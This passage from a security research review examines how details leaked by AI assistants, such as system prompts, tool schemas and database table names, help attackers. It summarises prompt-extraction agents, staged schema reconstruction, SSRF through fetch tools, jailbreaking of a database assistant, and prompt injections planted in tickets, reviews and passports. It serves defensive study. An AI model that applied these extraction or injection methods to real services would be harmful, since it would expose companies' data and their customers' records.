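There is good evidence that agents can gather such details themselves. The agent in *Shell or Nothing* (2025) receives only a range of network addresses and has to work out everything else about the target, with the goal of taking full control of a machine. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. An agent system called ARTEMIS found 9 valid vulnerabilities and did better than nine of the ten professionals. According to the researchers, agents had advantages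 in systematic enumeration, in pursuing several attacks at once and in cost, with some versions of ARTEMIS running at 18 dollars an hour against 60 for a professional.

Models' hacking capabilities have grown quickly since then. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives a February 2026 estimate that this length has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the trend. AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and another that no model had completed before in 3 of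 10.

However, the main obstacle in the worked example was detection, not labour. Long before language models, a simple script could send 3,000 probes with almost no effort, and an agent that sends the same 3,000 probes sets off the same alarms. Agents lower the value of a disclosure only if they need fewer probes to find the right combination. If an agent can rank the likely combinations so well that the right one is always among its first 30, it has a 97% chance of finding it unnoticed, and the two disclosed details add less than 3 percentage points to that chance.

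Tests on AISI's simulated networks can't show whether agents search that carefully, because the networks are undefended and the model starts with access. A leaked detail is worth least under these conditions, because a wrong guess only wastes some computation. AISI cautions that its evidence doesn't show how these capabilities carry over to defended, real-world systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests.

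Agents can also make a detail more valuable by raising the chance that an attack using it succeeds. A version number used to be of little use to someone who couldn't find the matching exploit and get it to work. PentestAgent, one of the systems in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), looks up published flaws online as part of its attack, and its best reported result is a success rate of 74.2% across 67 targets. With such a tool, an unskilled attacker could use the version number. A detail that is of little use against any one company could also be very useful for choosing targets, because an attacker could have agents question hundreds of support assistants and then pursue only the few whose answers point to a known flaw.

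The success rates probably overstate somewhat how well these systems perform. According to the survey, some systems exceed 70% on tests designed for them but fall below 30% on shared tests. The agents on the university network also reported more false findings than the professionals did, and an agent that treats a made-up table name as real will waste probes on it.

Better agents probably reduce the value of details they can easily guess or find, such as an ordinary table name on a system that nobody monitors. Details probably keep or gain value where each wrong attempt risks detection, or where they point directly to a known exploit. Measuring the effect would require running the same agent against the same defended application with and without the disclosed details.

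## Laboratory experiments on recovering prompts and database schemas

Most laboratory experiments measure how much of a hidden prompt or database schema an outsider can recover by sending messages to a model. Such recovery would come before an attack on connected infrastructure.

### Rebuilding a schema from visible queries

In *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, Klisura and Rios (2024) attacked text-to-SQL systems, in which a model turns a user's question into a database query. Their attacker starts with no knowledge of the database and can't query it directly, but can see the SQL that the model writes. The parcel company's hypothetical statistics assistant for shops would be open to this attack if it displayed its queries, but its support assistant would not, because customers never see the SQL.

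The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker sends 50 inputs, a mix of meaningless strings and questions about the structure of the database.
2. A separate model, GPT-4, reads the replies and drafts a schema. The draft includes tables that GPT-4 hasn't seen but would expect in such a database.
3. GPT-4 writes 30 further questions aimed at the gaps in the draft, and the attacker sends them.
4. GPT-4 goes through all the replies and compiles the table names, columns and data types.

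At the parcel company, GPT-4 might predict from a query on `shipments` that the database also has a table of depots. It would then write a harmless-looking question about which depot has the most late parcels, and the SQL for that question would contain the depot table's real name.

Klisura and Rios ran the attack on 200 databases from Spider and 95 from BIRD, two public collections for testing text-to-SQL systems. They attacked three models fine-tuned for the task (T5-Large, SQLCoder and Code Llama) and three general-purpose ones (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3). For comparison, they sent each model a single direct request for the schema.

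### F1 scores and the results

The experiment's measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a database has five tables, and the attacker's list contains four of their names and one invented name. Precision is the share of listed names that are real, here 4/5. Recall is the share of real tables that are on the list, also 4/5.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.8

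If the attacker adds five more invented names to the list, recall stays at 0.8, but precision drops to 0.4 and F1 to 0.53. A perfect list scores 1 on all three measures. A column counts as correct only if the attacker assigns it to the right table, and the strictest score also requires the right data type.

| Model | Tables, single request (Spider) | Tables, full attack (Spider) | Columns (Spider) | Columns and types (Spider) | Columns (BIRD) |
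|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| SQLCoder | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Code Llama | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The paper's abstract reports table-name scores of up to 0.99 for generative models and 0.78 for fine-tuned models. In the detailed results, however, the 0.99 score is for Code Llama, which the paper lists as fine-tuned. The results therefore don't show that fine-tuned models leak less.

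The single request did much worse than the full attack on every model, so a developer who tests an assistant by asking for its schema once will underestimate what it discloses. Table names were much easier to recover than columns, especially on BIRD. Using 300 initial inputs instead of 50 narrowed that gap, raising GPT-4's column score on BIRD from 0.35 to 0.60.

Models with similar F1 scores can differ in how useful they are to an attacker. On a further set of 100 databases, T5-Large and SQLCoder both scored about 0.77 for table names. T5-Large had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.77, while SQLCoder had a recall of 0.99 but a precision of only 0.66. An attacker using SQLCoder would therefore get nearly every real table name, but about a third of the names on the list would be wrong. T5-Large's shorter, more accurate list may be more useful when each wrong guess risks detection.

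### Recovery or guesswork

Some of the recovered names could be good guesses. Spider and BIRD are public, so their schemas may have been in the models' training data, and GPT-4 fills gaps with plausible tables. Klisura and Rios created the further set of 100 databases to rule out memorisation, and scores stayed high, with GPT-4 reaching 0.998 for table names. But they generated those schemas by prompting GPT-4, so the patterns it learned for a typical hospital or shop database may have influenced both the schemas and its reconstructions of them.

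*How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?* (2026) shows that a language model can correctly guess hidden parts of a database schema. GPT-4o-mini recovered hidden tables, columns and links between tables more often when the visible names hinted at them.

Guesswork probably explains only a small part of the table-name scores, though. In a separate test, Klisura and Rios sent only random strings, which gave the models no topic to respond to. Code Llama's replies were still enough to reconstruct table names with an F1 of 0.96 on Spider and 0.89 on BIRD. When the researchers instructed GPT-4 to reject nonsensical input, the guessing model had no real output to work from, and GPT-4's score fell from 0.65 to 0.01.

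The databases were small, averaging about 5 tables in Spider and 7 in BIRD, while a company's database can have hundreds or thousands. The models tested are also old, and replications on newer ones are hard to find. But the basic mechanism doesn't depend on a weak model, because any model that writes correct SQL has to use the real table names, and an attacker who sees enough of its queries can piece together the schema.

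The attack also worked less well when there was no SQL to read. Klisura and Rios tried a version of it on a chat model with a hidden persona of someone who has one brother and three sisters, loves dogs and lives in Alabama. The reconstruction correctly included the love of dogs and the home in Alabama, but described the siblings only as "a big family".

### Extracting prompts from 41 commercial models

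Zheng and colleagues automated prompt extraction with an agent called JustAsk. It has 28 techniques, half of which use a single message and half a longer conversation. For each target it picks the technique with the highest value of

r + √2 × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *r* is the technique's success rate so far, *N* the total number of attempts and *n* the number of attempts with that technique. The second term is large for techniques that JustAsk has barely tried, so it keeps experimenting instead of settling on the first one that works. It had 20 attempts per model.

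The 41 targets were 12 closed models, 23 models with publicly available weights and 6 community fine-tunes, which are versions that outside developers have trained further. JustAsk counted as successful against all 41. Closed models took 4.8 conversation turns on average, compared with 2.4 for models with public weights and 1.3 for community fine-tunes.

The techniques seem to matter less than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, an agent that made a plain request scored 0.80 for similarity to the real prompt within three attempts, while JustAsk scored 0.76. JustAsk exceeded 0.80 only when allowed more attempts, scoring 0.87 with five and 0.89 with ten.

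### Consistency and accuracy

JustAsk's 100% success rate depends on the threshold of 0.7 that Zheng and colleagues set for their consistency score. The score averages the similarity between answers to the same technique and the similarity between answers to different techniques. The success rate would be 73% at a threshold of 0.8 and 46% at 0.85.

A model can pass even when its answers contradict each other on a simple fact. Step3, from the Chinese company StepFun, scored 0.85 for repeated requests and 0.69 across techniques. With an average of 0.77, it counted as a success, although its answers named three different developers depending on the technique. The answers presumably agreed on generalities, which outweighed the contradiction.

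A model reached through a programming interface may have no system prompt to extract. Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a document it could quote, and JustAsk still counted this as a success. If nobody had supplied a system prompt, the model's denial was correct.

The content of the recovered prompts could also reflect behavior the models learned in training. Zheng and colleagues analyzed 46 recovered prompts, including five from Claude Code, and found that 96% mentioned avoiding harm and 91% mentioned being helpful.

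The results for finished products are better evidence because these products do have hidden prompts. JustAsk's version of the prompt for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming agent, scored 0.87 for similarity to the prompt in the product's public source code. The score for OpenAI's comparable Codex CLI was 0.67. The detailed results for Claude Code show that the 6,973 tokens came from five agents, with 1,707 from the main agent's prompt.

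The result most relevant to someone planning an intrusion is in an appendix, where Zheng and colleagues report that they originally planted secrets such as access keys in their test prompts. They dropped the idea because the secrets "proved impractical to extract" and rarely appear in real prompts, but they give no figures. The difficulty of extraction may depend on the models and the setup, since a later capture-the-flag study is titled *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026).

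### Longer prompts and less visible output

Li and colleagues tested whether extraction gets harder as applications become more complex. Using GPT-4o and their 150 prompts, they found that an existing attack recovered less with each increase in complexity. It also recovered less when users saw only the final answer.

The researchers' own method, ExtraHerO, starts from a generic outline of a system prompt, with places for the role, workflow, output format, tools and constraints. It fills in the outline part by part and stops or restarts when the replies no longer add useful information. They scored the results by similarity in meaning and by the share of the real prompt's key terms, including the names of tools and their inputs, that appear in the extracted version.

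| Method | Similarity in meaning | Key terms recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 50% | 17% |
| Asking the model to continue from the prompt's likely opening words | 61% | 20% |
| ExtraHerO | 75% | 31% |

ExtraHerO did best on both measures, but it still missed more than two thirds of the key terms on average, and results varied widely between prompts.

In one successful case, ExtraHerO recovered the names and purposes of all three tools used by an assistant for managing warehouse stock, as well as the rule that the assistant considers a new order when stock falls below ten units. The keyword score was 100%, but the extracted prompt also listed duties, such as regulatory compliance and supplier reliability, that weren't in the original. The keyword score works like recall, so it doesn't penalise invented content.

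Li and colleagues also attacked six agents that operate phones, web browsers or PCs. Older methods mostly recovered none of the agents' key terms, while ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77%, depending on the agent. The lowest figure was for SeeAct, a web agent with very wordy tool descriptions, but the extracted prompt was 78% similar in meaning to the real one. An attacker can evidently learn an agent's purpose and general workings while missing nearly all the specific names. Because every target ran on GPT-4o, the experiments don't show how other models would compare.

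### Recovering tool schemas

There is less evidence on tool schemas because most studies treat them as part of the system prompt and don't score them separately. The clearest example is AppAgent, a smartphone agent that Li and colleagues targeted. The extracted prompt listed the agent's functions for tapping, typing, long presses and swiping, with the correct name and data type of each input.

*IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on applications built from several cooperating agents. The attacker sees only the last agent's output, so the request has to make each agent disclose its instructions and pass both the disclosure and the request to the next. The researchers compare this to a computer worm. On average, the attack succeeded 87% of the time for system prompts and task instructions, and 92% for the layout of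 the system. It also targeted the agents' use of tools, but these averages don't show how often it recovered that information.

An attacker who wants the data behind a tool may not need its schema. In Zang and colleagues' method for collecting a tool's records, the attacker can generate plausible descriptions of the agent's other tools instead of obtaining the real ones.

### Instructions not to disclose

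All three main studies tested whether telling the model to keep its instructions secret helps. The answer depends heavily on what they measured.

Zheng and colleagues gave four models a known prompt and compared three versions of it. Without protection, the extracted text had an average similarity of 0.72 to the real prompt. A one-sentence request not to share the configuration reduced this by 6.0%, to 0.68. A much longer instruction that listed the known attack techniques reduced it by 18.4%, to 0.59. The short request did not help with Claude Opus 4.5, whose score rose from 0.60 to 0.62.

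The test prompts may have made these reductions look smaller than they were. The prompts were built from the same models' earlier outputs about themselves, so a model could score fairly high by describing its normal behavior without disclosing anything from the prompt. Measuring how much of the remaining 0.59 was leakage would require the score of a model that had never received the prompt.

Li and colleagues tested a defence that instructed the model to ignore requests for its prompt. The instruction reduced ExtraHerO's similarity score only from 81% to 73%, but it cut the share of key terms recovered from 50% to 15%. The drop in key terms is more relevant to connected infrastructure, because tool names and internal addresses are specific terms. However, ExtraHerO wasn't designed to get around such an instruction, and an attack that was might do better.

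As a defense, Klisura and Rios instructed the model to refuse nonsensical input and any question about the schema. This almost completely blocked the single direct request to GPT-4, reducing the F1 score for table names on Spider from 0.47 to 0.04. Under the full attack, the score fell only from 0.97 to 0.77 for GPT-4 and from 0.98 to 0.90 for Llama 2, and it barely changed for GPT-4 on the 100 new databases.

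An instruction like this can make a model refuse to recite its schema, but the application still has to output SQL, which contains table names. The parcel company's support assistant doesn't need to output table names, so the same instruction would probably protect it better. Defence studies covered later test stronger measures.

### From disclosure to intrusion

These experiments show that outsiders can recover much of what an application's model receives, sometimes in exact detail. They provide much less evidence about whether the recovered information leads to an intrusion, because almost all of them only measure how closely it matches the original. Klisura and Rios argue that a schema helps an attacker write precise SQL injections, but they didn't attempt one. Zheng and colleagues describe prompt extraction as the reconnaissance stage of a larger attack, but they didn't carry out the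 later stages.

Li and colleagues did test a follow-on attack, using prompt injection to try to make the chatbot output a harmless fixed phrase. The success rate rose from 13% without an extracted prompt to 77% with one from ExtraHerO. But they also worded the injection differently in the two conditions, so the wording may account for part of the increase. One older extraction method recovered less than 1% of the key terms, yet attacks that included its output succeeded 41% of the time. Most of the increase from 13% to 41% can't have come from knowing the real prompt. The experiment also tested only whether the chatbot would output a phrase, which is far from reading a database.

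Attackers may also be able to succeed without recovering the schema. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) tested attacks designed to extract private data from a database through applications in which one agent coordinates several others. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked sensitive data even when the attacker knew nothing about the database's structure, while Claude Sonnet 4 withstood every attack.

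## Complete attacks on purpose-built test applications

Some security researchers have gone further than the laboratory experiments by building their own applications and attacking them, starting with a question to the assistant and reaching a database or a cloud account. Their reports show which control was missing, and sometimes whether the attack used anything the assistant had disclosed.

### Nine attacks on one investment assistant

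Unit 42 built two versions of its investment assistant, one with the toolkit CrewAI and the other with AutoGen, and gave both the same instructions, models and tools. Most of the attacks worked with either toolkit, so Unit 42 blames design and configuration mistakes.

The three information-gathering scenarios exploited how the agents divide their work. The agent that talks to users has to know which other agents exist and what they do, so the attacker asked it for this information. To get another agent's instructions and tool schemas, the attacker usually only had to name that agent in the request. AutoGen's built-in handoff tools follow a documented naming pattern, so someone who recognises the toolkit already knows some of the tool names.

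Every scenario began in a new session, so the model had no record of earlier requests. But Unit 42, which played the attacker, had written the application and already knew every tool in it. Readers therefore have to work out from each later attack's requirements whether it depended on the earlier disclosures.

| Attack | What it reached | What the attacker had to know | Would the first three scenarios reveal it? | Missing control |
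|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an internal web page | A private server | The server's address | Not necessarily | Limits on the addresses that the web reader can fetch |
| Searching a shared folder | Credential files from the host machine | The folder's path | Often, because tool descriptions or instructions tend to state it | Keeping credentials out of folders that the code tool can read |
| Querying the metadata service | A cloud access token | Google's standard address and request format | No, but Google publishes both | Network restrictions on the code tool |
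| SQL injection | All users' transaction histories | A tool with an injectable input, and the table to read | The tool, yes; the table, perhaps | Input checks in the tool |
| Requesting someone else's transaction | That transaction | Its number | No | An ownership check in the tool |
| Planting instructions on a web page | A user's conversation history | The web reader's name and inputs | Yes | Filtering of the text that the web reader returns |

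Three of these six attacks (the folder search, the SQL injection and the planted web page) used information that the hidden instructions or schemas would reveal, but the attacker may have had other ways to get it. For example, a program running in the code tool can list the folders it has access to. The SQL injection is the best evidence that disclosure helps an attacker, because the attacker had to put doctored text into a specific input of a specific tool.

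The other three attacks needed only public or guessable information. The web reader had unrestricted network access, so an attacker who didn't know the private server's address could have used the reader to scan for it. The request for another user's transaction looked normal, and the only remedy Unit 42 lists is testing the transaction tool for flaws.

Unit 42 describes what each attack achieved but gives no success rates. It also published stricter instructions that forbid the agents from disclosing their tools, but warns that advanced injections could still bypass these instructions.

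### Forged requests to guessable addresses

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did measure success rates for SSRF attacks. Their test application, TicketOracle, is an assistant that answers questions about concerts. Its model's only tool fetches any web address the model supplies. An administrative service on the same machine holds users' phone numbers and home addresses and can delete accounts. For protection, the service relies on accepting requests only from that machine. An outsider can chat with the assistant and post reviews of events, but can't contact the administrative service directly.

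The researchers assume that the attacker knows about the fetching tool and can guess administrative paths that follow common naming conventions. They consider this normal for SSRF because default ports and metadata service addresses are predictable. In every attack, the attacker supplied the full internal address and the model only had to pass it to the tool, so the test starts after reconnaissance has ended.

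In April 2026 the researchers ran each attack ten times on each of seven models, and the table shows how many runs succeeded. They delivered the first four attacks through the chat, using a system prompt without restrictions. They delivered the last through a planted review, using a "hardened" system prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others.

| Model | Checking for a service on a port | Reading user records | Changing or deleting data | Same, with an empty reply | Planted review, hardened prompt |
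|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same application was highly vulnerable with one model and withstood every attack with another. A company can therefore change its exposure to attack by switching models, even if its code stays the same. The scores are less precise than they look because all ten attempts took place in one conversation. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals got shorter as the request was repeated, which shows that earlier attempts affected later ones. A model that had complied once may also have been more likely to comply again.

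The hardened prompt stopped all the direct attacks on all seven models. With the planted review, successes against Llama 3.3 rose from 6 out of 10 without the hardened prompt to 10 with it, while successes against GPT-oss fell from 5 to 0. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the hardening amplified the attack on Llama. But they had also rewritten the review for the hardened version, presenting it as an official update to the list of permitted addresses. The new wording may explain the increase.

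The published example of that review refers to the fetching tool by name, to the list of permitted addresses and to the keyword that the prompt tells the model to use when refusing. An outsider would be unlikely to guess all of this from naming conventions. The researchers knew it because they had written the prompt, whereas a real attacker would probably have had to extract it. The attack therefore used the kind of knowledge that prompt extraction provides, and it still failed on six of the seven models. Without a version of the review that omits these details for comparison, it is unclear whether they helped the attack succeed on Llama.

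Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested only defences in the prompt, but they consider checks in the application's code more important because those don't depend on the model following instructions. TicketOracle could have accepted an event number from the model and built the address itself. Network rules could have blocked requests to internal addresses, and the administrative service could have required a login.

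### A table name and the records behind it

Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, describes an attack in which the disclosure came first and the attacker then used it. The target was Pandora, a database assistant that the security company Trend Micro built for its tests in 2025. Pandora answers a question in four steps:

1. A model classifies the question, using a prompt that contains the database's table schema.
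2. A model translates the question into SQL.
3. The database runs the query, without any involvement of a model.
4. A model summarises the result for the user.

The attacker had an ordinary user's account and wanted employee records, which the instructions for the first two steps put off limits. Park thought the usual methods of prompt extraction would probably fail, so the attacker tried to find out how the service was organised rather than recover the prompts' exact wording. The attacker learned the name of the employee table by jailbreaking, which means phrasing a request so that the model disregards its restrictions.

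A direct request for the records produced an error. The attacker then supplied made-up example questions and answers that linked the user's name to the restricted tables, and repeatedly claimed that all the data was about this user. This led the model to write the forbidden query, and Pandora returned the records.

Pandora lacked a permission check outside the model. If it had queried the database through an account that could read only the user's own data, the database would have rejected the same SQL from the model.

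The successful request used restricted table names, but the attacker may not have needed Pandora to disclose them. The data came from Chinook, a public sample database whose employee table is called `Employee`, so the attacker could have guessed the name. Pandora's model also wrote the SQL, so a description in ordinary words might have been enough. The failed direct request doesn't show that the names were necessary, because the successful request also contained the made-up examples and the false claim. Park presents a single demonstration and gives no success rate.

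### A connector with a published flaw

Unlike a table name, a component that many companies use has flaws that anyone can look up, and anyone can download a copy to search for new ones. *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, published in 2026 by TrendAI, Trend Micro's AI security business, shows how this can work with a connector between models and PostgreSQL databases. The connector was built from Anthropic's reference code, and its packaged version had more than 100,000 downloads. It was supposed to let a model read a database without changing anything.

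That guarantee could be bypassed because the connector opened each query in read-only mode but accepted several SQL statements at once. A query could therefore end the read-only mode and continue with full write access. Anthropic's reference version was deprecated in July 2025, and the monitoring company Datadog published the flaw that August. The vulnerable package stayed available until early 2026, when TrendAI reported it to its host, Docker, which took it down.

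For the test, TrendAI put the connector behind an agent that handled support tickets. The database held the tickets, the replies that customers could read and a table of access tokens. The researchers submitted a ticket that looked like an internal procedure. In two tool calls, the agent read the tokens and used the flaw to write them into the replies, where the attacker could collect them.

The connector needed a patch or a replacement, but the agent's account also had permission to read every token, which a ticket agent has no reason to do. The connector's flaw only gave the attacker a way to get the tokens out. The agent also needs a legitimate way to post replies to customers, and the attacker might have extracted the tokens through that as well.

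Knowing that the parcel company's assistant used this connector could help an attacker even without a published flaw. When TrendAI asked a programming assistant running Claude Sonnet to examine the connector, the assistant first reported that access was read-only. When the researchers asked whether it was sure, it checked the source code and documentation and found the bypass within seconds. The flaw was already public by then, so this is weaker evidence than finding an unknown flaw would be. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a similar case, a connector for AWS with a published command-injection flaw. Such connectors often run on a developer's machine, where an outsider can't reach them directly but can reach them through planted text that the model reads.

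TrendAI remarks that the injected text "doesn't need to know the exact internals of the system", and one of its tests supports this. An agent extracted details from scanned passports and stored them in a database, and hidden text in one passport made it copy other customers' details into the attacker's own record. The text didn't name any tool. It did name the field in which the stolen details should appear, but the application showed that field to every customer on a confirmation page. TrendAI's ticket is a poorer example, because it directed the agent to the tokens table and used a flaw specific to the connector.

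The researchers then generated 200 versions of the hidden text and tried each on 13 models. Most major vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data in response to at least one version. This shows the problem is widespread, but not how often a typical attempt succeeds.

In a third test, a support ticket caused an agent to encrypt all the email addresses in a customer table. The attack had to use an encryption function that PostgreSQL offers, so the database type mattered. The table and column names, `customers` and `email`, were easy to guess. The researchers needed seven versions before the attack worked reliably, and they note that each failed version could alert the defenders. TrendAI didn't test whether disclosed details would reduce the number of versions needed.

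### Attackers with and without inside knowledge

All of these researchers knew their targets completely. None repeated an attack without the disclosed details, which they would have to do to apply the value formula. A few studies have compared attackers with and without inside knowledge, but that knowledge was mostly about things other than infrastructure.

The earliest is *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated workplaces for testing prompt injection. Its standard injection addresses the model by name and claims to come from the user, whom it also names. Using the correct names raised the success rate by only 1.9%. Wrong guesses, such as calling GPT-4o "Claude", weakened the attack significantly, so an attacker who uses a detail the model made up may do worse than one who uses no detail at all.

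Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simulated banking agent running on GPT-4o (*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, 2025). The injection was meant to make the agent email a customer's personal data to the attacker.

| Names used in the injection | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.7% |
| Wrong user or wrong model | 11.1% |
| Correct model | 14.3% |
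| Correct user | 15.8% |
| Both correct | 16.8% |

The pattern matches the earlier result, with a somewhat larger gain of 4.1 percentage points. But the main experiment combined 16 tasks with four versions of the injection. If this comparison used the same 64 combinations, each case accounts for about 1.6 points, and the entire gain is equivalent to two or three cases.

Knowledge made a bigger difference in the attack that Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied in *ToolTweak*. Their attacker offers a tool on a marketplace and keeps rewriting its name and description so that agents choose it over four competing tools. Without manipulation, each tool gets about 20% of the requests. On a DeepSeek model, an attacker who could see the competitors' descriptions and ten sample user requests raised their tool's share to about 82%. An attacker who knew only how often agents chose the tool reached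 about 60%.

Inside knowledge therefore added about 20 points, while trial and error alone added twice as much. Trial and error is usually harder against a support assistant. The marketplace attacker received exact usage figures after each of ten rounds and faced no risk of detection. Someone probing the parcel assistant would get vaguer feedback and might lose access, which should make advance knowledge more valuable. However, getting an agent to prefer a tool is much easier than getting data out of a database that checks permissions.

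*AgentXploit* (2026) comes closer to addressing what an attacker learns from a target's output. Its automated attacker refines injections over many attempts. In one condition, it no longer sees the target's responses or the record of the target's steps, only whether the attempt succeeded. However, this varies the feedback during an attack, and a customer of the parcel company would never see such a record.

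There is also indirect evidence that automated attackers mainly lack information. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that already had limited access to a Linux machine and tried to gain full control of it. Their main obstacle was finding a weakness rather than exploiting one. In one test, however, every model found the vulnerable program but then focused on other programs that were of no use. Disclosed details wouldn't help an attacker that fails to recognise which ones matter.

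### The missing measurement

*PolicySniff* (2026) describes a method for inferring when an agent must ask for human approval. It notes that measuring how accurately an attacker recovers such a rule doesn't show how much the rule helps the attack. Measuring that would require testing the same injection on the same deployments, with and without the recovered information. The paper adds that the *AgentDojo* result for names can't substitute for that test, because knowing a user's name is different from knowing which actions trigger an approval request.

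The same objection applies to tool schemas and table names. Neither Li and colleagues' follow-on attack nor the Pandora test resolves it, because the requests compared in each differed in more than what the attacker knew.

A proper comparison would use one application with one set of flaws and give every attacker the same number of attempts. One group would receive the real schema and another would receive nothing. A third group should receive a plausible but false schema, because a model may comply with a more detailed request even if the details are wrong. If the false schema worked as well as the real one, any benefit from the real schema would come from making requests more persuasive rather than from accurate knowledge of the application. The researchers should also record how many attempts each success took and whether monitoring detected the attempts.

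The experiment would have to be much larger than most of the tests so far. Each group would need about 290 independent attempts to detect a rise in the success rate from 20% to 30% at the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect). TrendAI has already completed 2,600 automated runs, so an experiment of this size is feasible. The code of the test applications built by Unit 42 and by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian is public, so other researchers could run the comparison without building a new target.

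## Measurements of live services and attacker traffic

The test applications in these attacks can't show how many working assistants would answer an attacker's questions. Akamai, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, tried to find out by questioning assistants on more than 170 hosts, and published the results in June 2026. The hosts came from the top 500,000 domains on Cisco's popularity list, and dozens ranked in the top 100,000. Akamai tested only assistants from specialist chatbot vendors, not ones that companies had built themselves.

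Akamai sent each question as a single message with no follow-up, and didn't use prompt injection or ask for the system prompt. *チャットボットセキュリティの盲点「AI偵察」とは* (Meiri, 2026), the Japanese edition of the post, describes the questions. Two were open questions about what the assistant could do and which kinds of request it had to refuse. Several were yes-or-no questions about document search, links to other systems and access to private data. The most specific question asked for every tool's exact name, purpose, inputs and output.

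| Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | 85% of prompts succeeded |
| Which requests it must refuse | 40% of prompts succeeded |
| Whether it can search documents or a knowledge base | 54% of prompts succeeded, all with a "yes" |
| Whether its platform takes in content automatically from other systems | 56% of assistants answered, and 37% of those said yes |

These figures leave out the question about tool names and inputs, which matters most for connected infrastructure. Of the answers included, a "yes" on automatic ingestion is probably the most useful to an attacker, and about 21% of the assistants asked gave that answer (37% of 56%). If the parcel company's assistant automatically indexed support tickets, anyone who can open a ticket could write text that the model later reads.

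The 85% is less alarming than it looks, because companies want customers to know what an assistant can do. Akamai says that not every answer was sensitive. The figure is close to the 80% that Zheng and colleagues found in the laboratory. Most of these answers are worth little by the value formula. An attacker would already expect a support assistant to search help pages, and confirming this reveals neither the database type nor an internal address.

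The answers are also self-descriptions, and some may be confabulated. Akamai questioned other companies' assistants from outside, so it presumably could not check the answers against the real configurations. Every answer about document search was "yes", which is also odd. Either no assistant denied having a knowledge base, or Akamai counted denials as failures, in which case the other 46% includes truthful answers as well as refusals.

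The first three figures are percentages of prompts, not of companies at risk. Assistants from the same vendor probably share default instructions, so the 170 hosts provide fewer than 170 independent tests. One vendor could also shift the percentages by changing its defaults.

Akamai calls its results a lower bound, because an attacker could ask follow-up questions. That is plausible, since the schema experiments also recovered far more through a series of questions than through one. Akamai's other argument, that assistants built in-house are at least as exposed, is a guess. They may have more infrastructure behind them, but their developers may also have tested them more carefully. Akamai has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies urgently need protection that monitors conversations as they happen. Akamai's *Agent Security* advertises a product that does this and detects leaks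 of system prompts.

### Agent builders without a login

Some companies leave their assistant's configuration open to the internet, which discloses more than the assistant's answers could. Intruder, a company that sells vulnerability scanning, looked for such cases and described them in a May 2026 article it contributed to The Hacker News. It used certificate transparency logs, public records of the certificates websites use for encrypted connections, to find about 2 million hosts with 1 million exposed services.

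Intruder found open installations of Flowise and n8n, two tools that let developers build agents and automated workflows. One Flowise installation showed visitors the entire logic of a company's chatbot service and a list of its credentials. Flowise hid the passwords and keys, but a visitor could still have used the tools connected to them. Another installation had tools for writing files and running code. Intruder counted more than 90 open installations in sectors including government, marketing and finance. Visitors could read and change the prompts and workflows.

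This kind of exposure bypasses the model. At the parcel company, this would be a staff page, open to anyone, where developers edit the system prompt and connect the shipments database. A stranger who found the page could read the tool schemas exactly as the developers wrote them, with no risk that the model had made up a table name. Telling the model to keep its tools secret wouldn't help. The remedy is to require a login, and Intruder blames much of the problem on software that comes with authentication switched off.

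The 90 installations are a minimum count. They can't be converted to a rate because Intruder doesn't report how many agent builders required a login, and most of the million services presumably weren't agent builders. Intruder also calls AI infrastructure more vulnerable than any other software it has investigated, but gives no figures for the other software.

In the same study, Intruder sent "Hello" to more than 5,200 servers running Ollama, a program for operating language models on one's own machines. About 31% answered without requiring a login. One model replied that it was an assistant "integrated with our cloud management systems" and could help with infrastructure deployment. If true, this would give an attacker a lead to follow. Intruder stopped there on ethical grounds, so it is not known whether the model had access to a cloud account or only a prompt describing such a role.

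A count of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers reachable without authentication would be more relevant to tool schemas, because such a server could give a stranger exact tool names and inputs. Help Net Security asked Akamai for that count in *Somewhere in your traffic logs, a bot is doing more than looking* (2026). Akamai named unauthenticated services as a main risk but gave no number.

### What strangers ask decoy servers

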